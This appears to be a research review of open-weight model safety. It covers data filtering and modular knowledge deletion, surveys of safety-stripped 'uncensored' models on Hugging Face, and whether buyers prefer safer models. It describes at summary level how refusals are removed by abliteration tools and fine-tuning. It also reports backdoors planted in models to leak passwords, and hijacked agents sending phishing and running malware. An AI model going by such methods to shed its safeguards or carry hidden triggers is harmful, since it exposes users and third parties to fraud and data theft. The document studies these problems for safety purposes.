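Dangerous biology depends partly on specialist facts, and a developer can remove many of the documents that contain them from the training data without making the model much worse at everyday tasks. Hacking knowledge is harder to filter out because it overlaps with ordinary programming knowledge. To fix a flaw in a program, a model has to understand how someone could exploit it, so text that teaches defence usually teaches attack as well. Casper and colleagues list this overlap as an unsolved problem for filtering.

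Removing the shared material would also hurt developers commercially. Bengio and colleagues note that strong coding ability is highly valuable to legitimate users but can also help attackers. A developer that filtered out enough programming text to make its model bad at hacking would probably lose customers to one that did not.

Models can also learn to hack through practice. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities this way, and filtering documents would not have prevented it. Wallace and colleagues saw weaknesses in gpt-oss, such as giving up too early, that every developer wants to fix for reasons unrelated to hacking. Fixing them would probably make a model better at hacking even if nobody intended it.

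### Knowledge in removable parts

Filtering requires a developer to train two models if it wants one with advanced virology for vetted laboratories and one without it for everyone else. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method called GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules) to get both from a single training run. The research company AE Studio led the work in collaboration with Anthropic.

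For each sensitive subject, GRAM adds a small group of extra neurons, called a module, to every layer of the model. The virology module learns from all the virology text in training, while the shared part of the model learns from only some of it (about half of the batches in the main experiment). Virology knowledge therefore collects in the module, which the developer can delete after training. With four subjects, each module can be kept or deleted, which gives 16 possible combinations.

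Roland and colleagues measure how much a model knows about a subject by comparing it with an ordinary model trained on everything:

compute ratio = training the ordinary model needs to predict text on the subject equally well / the ordinary model's full training

A ratio of 1 means that the model predicts the text as well as the fully trained ordinary one. A ratio of 0.6 means that it does only as well as the ordinary one did 60 percent of the way through training.

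In a small trial on children's stories, GRAM scored 0.95 on topics it was meant to keep, while separately filtered models scored 0.96. On a deleted topic, GRAM scored 0.61 and the filtered models scored 0.65. The main experiment used an 800-million-parameter model with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. GRAM's results were again close to those from filtering, and it used a fifth of the computing that five separate models would need.

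GRAM did better than filtering when half the training data had no subject labels, which is closer to real conditions. Scores on the deleted subjects were then 0.60 with GRAM and 0.85 with filtering, where lower is better. A filter treats an unlabelled virology paper as ordinary text, so the whole model learns from it. With GRAM, the virology module seems to absorb much of the paper because it already specialises in the subject.

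Even a ratio of 0.60 suggests that a model retains considerable ability in the removed subject, although part of that probably reflects general skill with language. In tests on models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters, the ratio for removed subjects fell as the models grew, with both GRAM and filtering. Larger models are still better at those subjects in absolute terms, according to the online summary of *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*.

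The evidence that GRAM resists tampering is weaker than the evidence in *Deep Ignorance*. Roland and colleagues tried to restore the deleted knowledge with about half a million tokens, roughly one six-hundredth of what O'Brien and colleagues used. GRAM resisted about as well as filtering and better than an unlearning method, but they describe this as a test against a limited adversary. They also measured how well the models predict text, not whether the models can carry out tasks, so the cybersecurity result does not show that deleting a module would stop a model from hacking.

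Before an open-weight release, the developer would delete the sensitive modules, and it could keep the full version on its own servers. This would weaken one commercial objection to filtering, because the developer could still sell the deleted abilities to approved customers. It would not help a defender who needs those abilities on a private machine, as Hugging Face did during the July 2026 attack.

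According to AE Studio, Amodei cited the research as promising for open-weight safety in his July statement. Anthropic was more cautious in *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, writing that it had not used GRAM in any production model and was not sure it ever would. It also warned that some dangerous abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) has since applied the underlying idea to models with 8 billion and 32 billion parameters. However, it adds removable parts after a model has learned from its main training data, and it targets unwanted behaviour rather than dangerous knowledge, so it does not show whether GRAM can keep dangerous knowledge out of a large model.

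### What developers report

Casper and colleagues checked how widely developers report safeguards of this kind. They took the ten organisations with the most downloads on Hugging Face that had released a general-purpose model in 2025, chose each one's most popular new model or model family, and read its technical documents:

| Safeguard or test | Developers that mention it, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Selecting training data for safety | 6 |
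| Testing what happens when someone tampers with the model | 1 (OpenAI) |
| Training the model to resist tampering | 0 |
| Releasing the model in stages | 0 |
| Ways to trace copies and derivatives | 0 |

Even six is a generous count, because Alibaba and Google wrote only one to three sentences each, and some of the others described data for later safety training rather than the kind of filtering that O'Brien and colleagues found to resist tampering. DeepSeek and Z.ai mentioned none of the five. However, developers may do safety work without reporting it, and the survey ends in October 2025, before Z.ai's staged testing of GLM-5.3.

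Casper and colleagues say that private companies currently have limited incentives to develop strong safeguards for open-weight models. That fits the economic models described earlier, in which developers have little reason to pay to prevent harm to third parties. Filtering takes little computing power, so compute is probably not the main obstacle. A larger obstacle is that a developer may discover a bad filter only at the end of a long training run, and may then have to train the model again.

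A company that runs tampering tests also risks a bad result, which would be a reason to delay the release and would need explaining. It can avoid both problems by not testing. There is also no standard test, and Casper and colleagues worry that developers could choose one that a superficial safeguard will pass.

### Which experiments needed open weights

These experiments only partly support a common argument for open release, which is that it makes safety research possible. OpenAI ran its worst-case study on its own model before anyone else could download it. Public access to DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen models made the comparison easier, but the researchers did not retrain those models, so hosted access would probably have been enough.

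O'Brien et al. and Roland et al. trained their own models because even full access to a finished model doesn't show how different training data would have changed it. Both relied on public datasets, and O'Brien et al. also used an open-weight Llama model to help write their blocklist. The open data was more important than the open-weight model, and most open-weight developers do not publish their training data.

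Access to weights matters most for checking other people's claims about tamper resistance. When outside teams attacked supposedly durable defences, the estimate of how long the best ones last fell to several hundred fine-tuning steps. Researchers can do some of this work through services that let customers fine-tune a closed model, but the provider controls what they may change. O'Brien and colleagues released their models so that others could attack and study them, but Casper and colleagues report that some major open-weight developers put legal and technical obstacles in the way of good-faith testers or do not consistently promise them legal protection.

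Developers have been slow to adopt training-data filtering. Six of the ten developers report some selection of training data, but none of these studies identifies a leading open-weight model with filtering as thorough as that in *Deep Ignorance*. The clearest example of a safeguard reaching a popular open-weight model is gpt-oss, for which OpenAI reused filters it had built for GPT-4o, a closed model.

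## Safety-stripped models on model hubs

Many people who remove a model's refusals publish the result. Hugging Face hosts thousands of these safety-stripped models, which their makers usually label "uncensored". Counts by three research teams give a fair idea of how many exist and who makes them, but a much weaker idea of how many people use them or for what.

### The 10a Labs census

For the latest count, 10a Labs (2026), in *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, searched Hugging Face for 55 terms that suggest missing safeguards, including Chinese and Japanese ones. The AI security company also went through everything that 15 prolific accounts had published. This produced 17,727 candidate repositories (a repository is a page that holds a model's files). GPT-5 then rejected about 30 percent of the candidates as irrelevant and sorted the other 12,360:

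| Type | Repositories |
|---|---|
| Original safety-stripped models | 3,471 |
| Compressed copies | 8,164 |
| Merges with other models | 547 |
| Malicious datasets | 178 |

All of these appeared between January 2024 and early March 2026. Nobody checked GPT-5's labels by hand, and 10a Labs did not measure how many were wrong or how many models the search missed, so the totals are approximate.

New originals appeared at a rate of about 89 a month until late 2025 and about 338 a month after that. 10a Labs attributes the jump to Heretic, a free tool released in November. It automates abliteration, a technique that edits a model's weights so that the model stops refusing. This used to require specialist knowledge, but it can now take a few minutes, according to WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026). The number of accounts that had published at least one original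 grew from roughly 640 to 1,055.

Heretic probably doesn't explain the whole increase. It accounted for 54 percent of new originals in early 2026. If that share held for the whole period after its release, people made about 155 a month without it, well above the earlier average of 89. Some of those may be Heretic models whose makers did not say so, since 21 percent of all originals carry no sign of how they were made. The earlier average also covers 22 months, so the monthly number may already have been rising before Heretic came out.

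People mostly strip safeguards from small, popular models. Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and Mistral's models make up 84 percent of the Western-origin repositories whose base model 10a Labs could identify, and Alibaba's Qwen makes up 80 percent of the Chinese-origin ones. Chinese models' share of new repositories was 1 percent in early 2024 and has been roughly half since spring 2025. 10a Labs thinks people choose Qwen because it is widely used, not because it is Chinese.

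A developer therefore can't expect better refusal training to keep a popular model off these lists. Microsoft's Phi may be an exception. In *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj (2025) found that Phi's share of stripped models fell from 3.5 to 1.4 percent after March 2025, and suggested its safeguards may be harder to remove. He didn't test this, and Phi models may have attracted less interest.

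Size affects how much a stripped model can do. About 41 percent of the repositories in the census contain models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, which run on a good laptop. Even gpt-oss-120b, which is at least 15 times as large, could not complete Wallace and colleagues' simulated network attacks without hints. A small stripped model from 2025 could write a convincing scam email but is unlikely to do better than gpt-oss-120b on these attacks.

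### Why the counts differ

By July 2025, Lin, Li and colleagues had found 11,598 models without working safeguards (*Consiglieres in the Shadow*, 2025). They report that Hugging Face hosted more than 700,000 language models, but they examined only 17,104, most of which they found by searching for terms such as "uncensored".

Running every model would have taken too long, so Lin and colleagues trained a program to infer from a model's history whether it is uncensored. For example, if a model's page says it was made by training an uncensored model further on toxic text, the program labels it uncensored too. The program was correct for about 99 percent of the models that people had already labelled. The team also gave 55 harmful prompts to 84 of the uncensored models and 22 ordinary ones. The uncensored models answered 69 percent of the prompts without refusing, compared with 23 percent for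 the ordinary ones.

Lin and colleagues' total is very close to the number of originals and compressed copies in the 10a Labs census, but the two studies counted different things. 10a Labs included a model only if someone had deliberately removed its safeguards, while Lin and colleagues included any model without adequate safeguards, even if it never had them. One example is Mistral-7B-v0.1, which Mistral released without any moderation.

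| | Lin and colleagues | Sokhansanj | 10a Labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data up to | 1 July 2025 | 9 September 2025 | Early March 2026 |
| Repositories | 11,598 | 8,608 | 12,360 |
| What counts | Models without working safeguards, including those that never had any | Models whose names, tags or descriptions suggest that someone removed safeguards | Models that someone deliberately stripped, their copies and merges, and related datasets, since January 2024 |
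| Compressed copies | 75% | 48% | 66% |

Sokhansanj also tested whether the labels are accurate. He put 50 unsafe requests to 20 modified models and five unmodified ones. On average, the modified models complied with 80.0 percent of the requests and the unmodified ones with 19.2 percent. An "uncensored" label is usually accurate, but some models with that label still refuse quite often. The unmodified models were also far from safe, and one from DeepSeek complied with 39 percent of the requests.

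### Downloads and the rest of the hub

Lin and colleagues report an average of 15,461 downloads per model, but 92 percent of the models had no more than 10,000. That average implies about 179 million downloads across all 11,598 models, and the ten most popular account for 47 percent of them. Without those ten, the average falls to about 8,100.

The most downloaded models on the list are also the least typical. Mistral-7B-v0.1 has the most downloads, at 20 million, and three early GPT-Neo models together have 24 million. People download these models for many reasons, so the average number of downloads is a poor measure of demand for models that never refuse.

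Many downloads don't involve a person. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) used internal records to analyse Hugging Face's complete download history from June 2020 to August 2025 (four of the nine authors work at Hugging Face). They found that outdated software keeps automatically fetching old models that no one is using. To limit this distortion, they counted one download per user per day and excluded models more than a year old from some results. The researchers who counted uncensored models had only the public totals, which include the automatic downloads.

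Sokhansanj's narrower definition gives a much smaller download total than Lin and colleagues' average implies. The 8,608 repositories he counted had 43.1 million downloads, although the hub had no figures for about a tenth of the repositories. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an ordinary model, had 38.4 million alone. Five accounts served 61 percent of the downloads from the repositories he counted.

Longpre and colleagues' data cover 2.2 billion downloads, so Sokhansanj's total would be about 2 percent of the hub's downloads, from about 0.4 percent of its models. The comparison is rough because Sokhansanj's figures include repeat downloads that Longpre and colleagues removed, which makes 2 percent too high. But the hub also hosts image, speech and classification models, and models that generate text made up only about a fifth of downloads in 2025, so the share among language models would be several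 times higher.

Across Hugging Face, the number of repositories is a poor measure of how much models are used. Longpre and colleagues found that more than a million of its 1.88 million models had fewer than 200 downloads each, and that 2,875 models accounted for half of all downloads. A rise from 89 to 338 new stripped models a month could therefore mean a large increase in use or almost none, depending on whether any of the new models became popular.

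### Why deleting one copy rarely removes a model

In the 10a Labs census, each original has 2.4 compressed copies on average, but one account raises that figure. Its 192 originals have about 1,800 copies, or more than nine each, while the remaining originals average fewer than two.

Most people who compress stripped models did not make them. They take whatever is public, sometimes at users' request, and convert it into formats that run on home computers. Only 24 percent of the accounts that published an original also published compressed copies. If Hugging Face deletes an original, the copies stay up under other people's names. Some are also on Ollama, which has its own library of models for people to run on their own machines. Lin and colleagues found that 33 percent of the models they had identified on Hugging Face were also on at least one of five other hubs.

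Three accounts made 52 percent of the compressed copies of safety-stripped models, while more than a thousand accounts published the originals, most of them only one each. Closing those three accounts would remove far more files than pursuing individual makers. The copies might reappear, though, because much of the compression is automated and anyone who still has an original can compress it again.

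One of the three accounts, with 936 copies, has since disappeared from Hugging Face. 10a Labs says that copies of the account's models persist elsewhere, but it did not count them and does not say who removed the account.

Closing a large account would also remove many harmless models. Another of the three accounts in the 10a Labs census has published more than 26,000 models, and only 364 of them are copies of stripped ones. Compression is a normal service, and Longpre and colleagues found that three groups specialising in it accounted for more than 22 percent of the hub's recent downloads.

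According to Lin and colleagues, Hugging Face generally acts on user reports and does not screen models before they appear. They found that 16.52 percent of the uncensored models they studied carried a "Not-For-All-Audience" mark, and they treat this as the share that the hub had identified as breaking its rules. That may overstate the hub's role, because they don't show that its staff, rather than the uploaders, applied the marks. Marked models remain available. The figure also doesn't measure how often Hugging Face deletes models, because deleted models could not be counted.

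Lin and colleagues reported their findings to all six hubs. Two of the smaller ones, OpenCSG and WiseModel, promised to improve their services.

### What people build with them

10a Labs also searched GitHub, a site where programmers publish code, and found 1,643 applications that use or recommend a stripped model. Of these, 37 percent were general chatbots, 16 percent were cybersecurity tools, and 16 percent were programs for processing documents. The company classed 411 applications (25 percent) as explicitly malicious and the other 1,232 as ambiguous.

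10a Labs classifies none of the applications as harmless, because it treats the choice of a stripped model as deliberate and therefore as grounds for doubt. It also defines "malicious" broadly, covering hacking, fraud, malware and any content that "specifically exploits the absence of safety guardrails", which could include erotic fiction. Only nine of the applications were dedicated malware generators.

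The classification is evidence that people have published several hundred tools whose stated purpose depends on a model that doesn't refuse, but not that anyone has used them to commit a crime. The 1,643 applications have about 11,600 stars in total (a star is roughly a bookmark), an average of seven each, so many probably have few users apart from their authors.

Lin and colleagues reached a much lower figure in 2025. Two security professionals reviewed 229 GitHub applications and judged 14 of them, or 6 percent, to be malicious. All 14 were for role-play or storytelling that the team classed as "not safe for work", including one that imitates Hitler. The team thought most of the applications had benign purposes. More malicious tools may have appeared since then, but different definitions probably account for some of the gap between 6 and 25 percent.

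The number of new applications also didn't follow the supply of models. It rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025, and the increase started months before Heretic came out. 10a Labs links this growth to Ollama, which made models much easier to install. One family of stripped models, available in Ollama's library by default, powers 30 percent of the applications. Convenience therefore seems to matter more to developers than a choice of thousands of models.

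Criminals do obtain some of the models. Lin and colleagues found 32 listings involving uncensored models on three underground forums. About 20 advertised a service, and in the rest, experienced users explained how to build one. The team also identified 52 web services that ran on such models, including 37 for sexual role-play and 10 for hacking or malicious code. They describe all of these uses as cybercriminal, although sexual role-play between an adult and a chatbot is legal in many places. Most of the services also offered ordinary or closed models, so the harmful output didn't necessarily come from the uncensored ones.

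Legitimate companies sell access to stripped models too. Venice.ai, which hosts many AI models, commissioned a stripped version of a Mistral model and charges for its use. This confirms that some customers will pay for fewer refusals. Most hosts have not done the same. In October 2025, Sokhansanj found only one uncensored model among the 529 on OpenRouter. Hosts may worry about their reputation or the law, or they may see too little demand, since people who want such a model can run one at home.

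### Reasons for wanting fewer refusals

Many people have ordinary reasons for wanting a model that refuses less. WYSU reports that users complain about chatbots refusing harmless requests. Security researchers have to work with malicious code and commands, as Hugging Face's staff did during the July 2026 attack. Police might use a stripped model to simulate a terrorist attack. Lin and colleagues found some models advertised as helping with medicine and anatomy.

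Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote Heretic, also makes a political argument. He told NPR that a very small group of companies decides what is acceptable, and that the powerful will stay in power forever if they alone have unrestricted models. He compares an AI model to a search engine, which criminals can also use. The comparison works for information that anyone could look up, but it is weaker when the model does the work itself, such as writing an exploit, or encourages the user. Samuel Hunter, a counterterrorism researcher, describes stripped models cheerfully praising a plan to build a bomb.

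Most of these legitimate users need help with one subject, but stripping a model affects many subjects. In Sokhansanj's tests, modified models complied more often in every category of harm. For requests such as designing a phishing message, compliance rose from almost zero to more than 75 percent. Someone who strips a model to get franker medical answers and then publishes it has also published a model that helps with fraud. The hub's operators cannot tell from the file whether a downloader wants medical answers or help with fraud.

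### From repositories to harm

Nobody can tell from these counts how much harm stripped models have done. Neither the developer nor the hub can see what people ask a model they run on their own computers. A fraudster might use one downloaded model for years, while a researcher might download a hundred without harming anyone. WYSU found only anecdotes about actual use, such as posts in extremist chat rooms and on crime forums.

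The counts don't measure marginal risk either. A fraudster who uses a stripped model to write an email might have managed with an ordinary one, which also complies with some unsafe requests, or with a jailbroken closed model. The counts could also miss the most dangerous users, because a well-funded group that strips a large model for its own use has no reason to upload it.

All three teams found most of their models because the makers advertise them as uncensored. Anyone who plants a backdoor has to hide it, so these searches would miss tampered copies. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* describes two recent backdoor experiments. The security company ProjectDiscovery hid a backdoor in a small Qwen model, which leaked a software project's passwords and keys when triggered. Pillar Security and Fujitsu planted one by changing about 0.02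 percent of a model's parameters. These demonstrations show that such tampering is possible, but not how common it is on model hubs.

In a joint paper, Microsoft and Nvidia advise firms to check where a model came from before they test how it behaves, because testing can't establish what a file is. Compressing a model changes the file, so the original developer's digital signature can't be used to verify a compressed copy, and the user has to trust whoever made it. Microsoft and Nvidia recommend that firms record any unsigned model as an open risk.

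## Whether users and buyers choose safer models

A company that follows Microsoft and Nvidia's advice might reject an unsigned model because nobody can vouch for the file. Openness discourages harmful models only if many users also reject models because of how they behave, and developers lose enough users to notice. The available adoption figures show no clear case of users leaving an open-weight model because of a safety report. The figures are too coarse to rule out a small effect, but they show that users respond strongly to price.

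### Use before and after the adverse reports

CAISI's September 2025 evaluation found DeepSeek's models much easier to jailbreak and hijack than American ones. CAISI also reported that downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen by nearly 1,000 percent since January. That growth came before the report, so it cannot be a response to the findings, but it shows that weak safeguards, which anyone could have discovered with a public jailbreak, had not stopped DeepSeek from growing quickly. TechRepublic adds that DeepSeek V3.1 received 97.5 million queries on OpenRouter in its first four weeks, about 25 percent more than the American open-weight model in the comparison received in its first month.

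The figures from after the report are mixed. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 leading open-weight language models. In January 2026, DeepSeek had 31.1 percent of the open-model tokens it counted on OpenRouter, more than any other developer. But downloads of DeepSeek's V3.2 model fell well short of a target based on the model's size and age, while downloads of gpt-oss-120b were roughly 17 to 20 times the target for that model.

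Safety may not explain this difference, even though gpt-oss appears to have resisted jailbreaks far better. Z.ai's GLM 4.7 also fell well short of its target, and none of CAISI's five assessments covers that model. Downloads are also a poor measure of how much people use large models, because a company can download one copy and serve it to thousands of customers. That may be how DeepSeek led on OpenRouter with so few downloads of V3.2.

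Totals by country are even harder to interpret. Chinese developers' lead over American ones in cumulative downloads grew from 23 million in August 2025 to 428 million in March 2026. Most of the growth came from Alibaba's Qwen, which the September report did not evaluate. Cumulative totals also never fall, so a loss of users would appear only as slower growth.

A month after its release, Kimi K2 Thinking had only 10 percent as many downloads as DeepSeek R1 had at the same age, and less than 5 percent as many as gpt-oss, according to CAISI. These downloads came before CAISI published its findings, so the model's size is a more likely explanation for the low count than the findings are. Kimi K2 Thinking has about a trillion parameters, and about three-quarters of the downloads in Lambert and Brand's data are of models with fewer than 10 billion.

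The timing is clearer for Kimi K3. UK AISI and CAISI published their assessment a week after the hosted version came out. By then, Moonshot had paused new subscriptions, which CMSWire's *Everything You Need to Know About Kimi K3* attributes to the model's popularity. *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (Nolan, 2026) reported that by late August, the legal technology firm Harvey had built a product on Kimi K3, and Moonshot was in early talks with Microsoft, Amazon and Google about hosting it.

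The economic models would predict Harvey's choice, because the network attacks that worried the institutes would mostly hurt other companies, not Harvey's customers.

Users may also not know whose safety record to check. In August, developers praised an anonymous model called Ox Alpha before Z.ai confirmed that the model was its own. Those developers couldn't have considered CAISI's mixed findings on Z.ai's GLM-5.2 unless they had guessed who made Ox Alpha.

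### Price, ability and publicity

Even a sharp fall in use after a safety report would not prove that the report caused it, because prices and rival models change all the time. Sinolytics' *China's cheap AI flood* lists DeepSeek V4 Flash at $0.28 per million output tokens and Claude Opus 4.8 at $25, about 89 times as much. When Tencent and Nvidia each offered a new model for free, usage moved heavily towards free models, and total token volume rose by about 150 percent in one week. Some of that traffic probably came from jobs that nobody would have paid for, but if a developer lost 5 percent of its users because of a safety report, the loss would still be very hard to detect in a week like that.

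Ability matters too, but mostly up to a point. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* says that users liked DeepSeek R1 and V3 because the models were free to use and adapt, fairly cheap to run and good enough for many purposes, not because they were the best at everything. RedMonk's *How to Think About Open Weight Models* also argues that what matters is when open models become good enough, and suggests that they did so between April and July 2026. A model can therefore gain users by crossing that threshold, whatever its safeguards, and lose them when something better comes out. Meta's models had 37.4 percent of open-model tokens on OpenRouter in January 2025. A year later, none was among the ten most used open models, and no CAISI assessment had covered them.

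A government warning about a model may deter a bank but also alert hobbyists to a cheap and capable model. The DeepSeek report criticised the models' performance and cost as well as their security, so a customer who left after reading it might not have left because of safety.

Early popularity can also sustain itself. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, describes a cycle in which low prices and openness attract users, wide use leads to improved versions, and those versions attract more users. Qwen had more than 100,000 derivatives on Hugging Face by March 2026. A developer with that many derivatives might keep growing long after a bad report.

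RedMonk cites a claim that Chinese open-weight models' share of enterprise tokens on OpenRouter rose from 4.5 percent in early 2025 to 63 percent by the summer of 2026. CAISI published all five of its assessments during roughly this period. If the claim is right, the assessments did not cause a mass departure from these models, though the share might have grown faster without them. Sinolytics notes that OpenRouter's customers tend to be independent developers and startups that watch their costs. They probably care more about price than typical businesses do.

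### What popular models have in common

*Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares popular models with unpopular ones, using February 2026 data on 2.67 million Hugging Face models. It excludes models less than six months old, repositories smaller than 300 megabytes and models with fewer than two likes, which leaves 66,909. It then compares the top 10 percent with the bottom 80 percent on 31 features, ranked once by monthly downloads and once by likes.

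Popular and unpopular models differed most consistently in their documentation. The description page, or model card, had a median of 451 words for models with many downloads and 234 for the others. Popular models' cards also had more code examples and more links to papers and source code. Given one popular and one unpopular model at random, a program trained on these and other features, such as file size, would rank the popular one higher about 86 percent of the time.

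The study could not have detected a preference for safer behaviour, because none of its 31 features measures whether a model refuses dangerous requests, resists hijacking or gives harmful advice. The closest feature is whether a model uses SafeTensors, the format that defends against hidden code. Popular models used it slightly more often, but the difference only just exceeded the level that Wu and colleagues count as small, and it mattered only when popularity was measured by downloads. They also see the format mainly as a way to help software load a model.

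Wu and colleagues read 18 popular model cards and found that 12 discussed intended uses, limitations, risks or misuse. They did not read a comparable sample of unpopular cards, so this doesn't show that discussing these topics attracts users. A developer can also describe a risk in a card without having reduced it. The main result calls for similar caution, because a famous laboratory is likely to write longer cards and to attract downloads through its name. Wu and colleagues did not control for reputation beyond checking different types of contributor, and they make no claim about causes.

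Users may also have little safety information to act on. *Model Hubs and Beyond* (Kadasi, Kondam and colleagues, 2025) studied the 500 most downloaded Hugging Face models for sentiment analysis, which labels text as positive, negative or neutral. It found that 96 percent of the model cards had no information on bias, risks or limitations.

Kadasi and colleagues then tested the models as released and found a correlation of at most 0.27 between download rank and performance, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect match. If users often miss the best-performing model, which they could find with public tests, they are unlikely to do better with safety, which is harder to check. However, the data date from 2024 and cover only small models that sort text into categories. People may be more careful when choosing a model to run their customer service.

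### A test with clinicians

Doctors should be better than most people at recognising a harmful answer. *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 26,804 comparisons in which clinicians chose the better of two AI answers to a medical question without knowing which models had written them. More than 736 clinicians from over 28 countries took part. They also rated answers from −2 to +2 on several criteria, including harmlessness. A negative score meant a clinically serious problem.

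The most preferred model was not the one with the fewest harmful answers:

| Model | Preference rank (out of 12) | Ratings that found a harm problem |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 1 | 18.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 | 7.2% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 3 | 5.0% |
| GPT-5 | 4 | 14.5% |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 11 | 6.8% |
| GPT-4o | 12 | 15.7% |

The top two models' preference scores were so close that their margins of error overlap. The models also answered different sets of questions. Some, including GPT-4o, had to interpret heart traces, which nearly all the models that tried did badly. Elhassan and colleagues warn against treating the table as a safety ranking.

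The individual votes are more encouraging. Clinicians rated both answers for harmlessness in 5,162 comparisons. They chose the answer they had rated less harmful in 54 percent of these and the more harmful one in 4 percent, and they rated the two answers equally in the other 42 percent. So when clinicians saw a difference in harm, they chose the safer answer about 93 percent of the time (54 out of 58). Part of that agreement may be a halo effect, since the same person voted and gave the ratings, and someone who likes an answer may rate it generously on everything.

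Length, clarity and completeness predicted the votes slightly better than accuracy and harmlessness did, but the two groups of features overlapped a good deal because clear, complete answers were often accurate too. Refusals made almost no difference, but they were rare, so this is weak evidence about whether clinicians mind them.

The results suggest that experts prefer safer answers when they can see which is safer. Choosing a model is harder because a buyer has to predict thousands of answers from a few examples. Most buyers also lack a doctor's training, and the clinicians were judging a kind of harm they have a professional duty to prevent. The study doesn't show whether anyone would reject a model because it could help a stranger commit a crime.

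Which model is safer can depend on the kind of harm being tested. Among the models with published scores, gpt-oss had the highest rate of harm problems and DeepSeek-Chat the lowest, but the American models did better in CAISI's jailbreak tests. The tests asked different questions, but a model can resist criminal misuse and still give poor medical advice. If hospitals reward one kind of safety and regulators ask for another, developers will get conflicting signals about what to improve.

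### What businesses pay for

Many model failures harm the businesses that use the models, so businesses have more reason than most individuals to care about safety. Hijacking should worry them in particular. In CAISI's tests, attackers' planted instructions were on average 12 times more likely to work on agents using DeepSeek's most secure model than on those using leading American models. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away users' passwords.

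American businesses still buy mainly from closed developers. Nolan reports data from Ramp, which tracks its business customers' spending. In July 2026, Anthropic's market share among those businesses was 43.5 percent and OpenAI's was 39.7 percent. Among businesses that spend money on AI, the share paying for platforms that serve open-weight models rose from 4.5 percent in January to 6.1 percent in July. That share leaves out companies that run models on their own hardware.

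Closed models' large share might reflect concern about safety, but these models are also more capable and take less technical work to use. Ramp's economist, Ara Kharazian, concludes that businesses won't pay extra for the best model when a cheaper one is good enough. Anthropic's Fable 5, which many considered the most advanced model available, made up only 6 percent of the tokens businesses bought from Anthropic. Businesses might also be unwilling to pay for extra safety, although spending data alone can't show that.

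When companies explain why they moved to open-weight models, they mostly talk about money:

- **Revolut**, a European digital bank, moved 2,000 engineers from Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding tools to Chinese open-weight models, and its coding costs fell by 90 percent, according to Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?*
- **SAP**, a German software company, replaced some of the most expensive models in its products with cheaper open-weight ones.
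- **Thomson Reuters** moved document-review work from Claude to a model it had developed from Qwen. Its chief technology officer said that companies could get good results at lower cost by specialising an open model.
- **Harvey** said that the model it had trained from Kimi K3 did better than leading American models on complex legal tasks.

Nolan mentions one safety-related reason for companies to choose open weights. They want assurance that nobody will use their data to train competing products, and running a model on their own machines helps with that. But it helps equally whether the model answers questions about bombs or refuses to.

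Surveys measure companies' plans better than they measure how companies weigh safety. Cybernews reports that the consultancy Capgemini found nearly six in ten senior executives at large companies planned to use more open-weight models over the next year. Capgemini has a commercial interest in the subject because it helps companies adopt AI. The result shows that cheaper open models appeal to executives, but it doesn't show how they rank cost against safety or security, and they may not carry out their plans.

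A business can care about safety without choosing the safest model. It might set a minimum standard and then buy the cheapest model that meets it. It might also rely on its own defences. Mazin Gilbert of the Agentic AI Foundation told an audience at Web Summit that businesses are responsible for securing the whole system they deploy, whether the model in it is open or closed. A bank that filters every input and output may reasonably care less about a model's built-in refusals. If buyers behave this way, a developer would lose customers over an adverse safety report only if the report showed that its model fell below their minimum standard. A developer whose model was already above that standard would gain little from further safety work.

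### What enthusiasts want from a model

People who run models at home often want fewer restrictions. In *Open AI in the Wild*, Lee, Howison and colleagues (2026) studied r/LocalLLaMA, a large Reddit forum for people who run and modify open models. They used software to group 52,518 posts from March 2023 to January 2025 by topic, then closely read 134 of the most discussed posts and their comments.

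Forum members valued control, privacy and low running costs. One complained that an unannounced update to a hosted model had broken their work. Another used AI in therapy and needed to keep patients' information on a local machine. A third calculated that processing 8 billion tokens at home cost $20 in electricity, compared with $400 through the cheapest hosted service. But they did not always choose open models. Some found the software hard to install, and others thought closed models were better at languages other than English or cheaper for heavy workloads.

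Many users saw refusals as a defect. They called closed models' safety filters "paternalistic", and one compared a restricted model to "a dull knife that can't cut". They used uncensored models for horror stories and erotic role-play, among other things. They worried little about misuse, arguing that bad actors will always exist whether or not open models are available.

Members were more careful about risks to themselves. They warned that restricting open models could push people towards a black market, where files would be less trustworthy than those on Hugging Face or GitHub.

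The forum also shows that public criticism can improve open models when users care about the fault. Members challenged benchmark results that looked selective, reported models that failed their own tests and complained when updates broke older files. According to Lee and colleagues, people who had posted a model usually responded by running new tests or releasing a better version. Supporters of openness describe this process, but here it mostly made models more useful rather than safer. Members' requests for the next version of Google's Gemma included looser content filters.

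These views come from a self-selected group. Lee and colleagues chose the posts with the most comments, which probably favoured controversial subjects, and did not try to estimate how many members held each view. The study also ends before most of the growth in Chinese models' use and before the CAISI reports, so it is better evidence of what enthusiasts want than of how they respond to a safety warning.

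### How to measure the effect of safety

A researcher could learn more from existing download records by comparing each model in an adverse report with a similar model that no report covered:

effect = change for the reported model − change for the comparison model

If a model's weekly downloads fall by 20 percent in the month after a CAISI report, while downloads of a model of similar age, size, price and ability fall by 10 percent, the report's estimated effect is a fall of 10 percentage points. Lambert and Brand have recorded daily download totals since July 2025, before the first of the five CAISI reports, so the download data for such a comparison exist.

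The reports on Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek V4 Pro did not test refusals, so they could serve as a comparison. If downloads fell only after the reports that found weak safeguards, safety would explain the drop better than government attention alone. But five reports are very few, and a rival's release in the same week could distort any of the comparisons.

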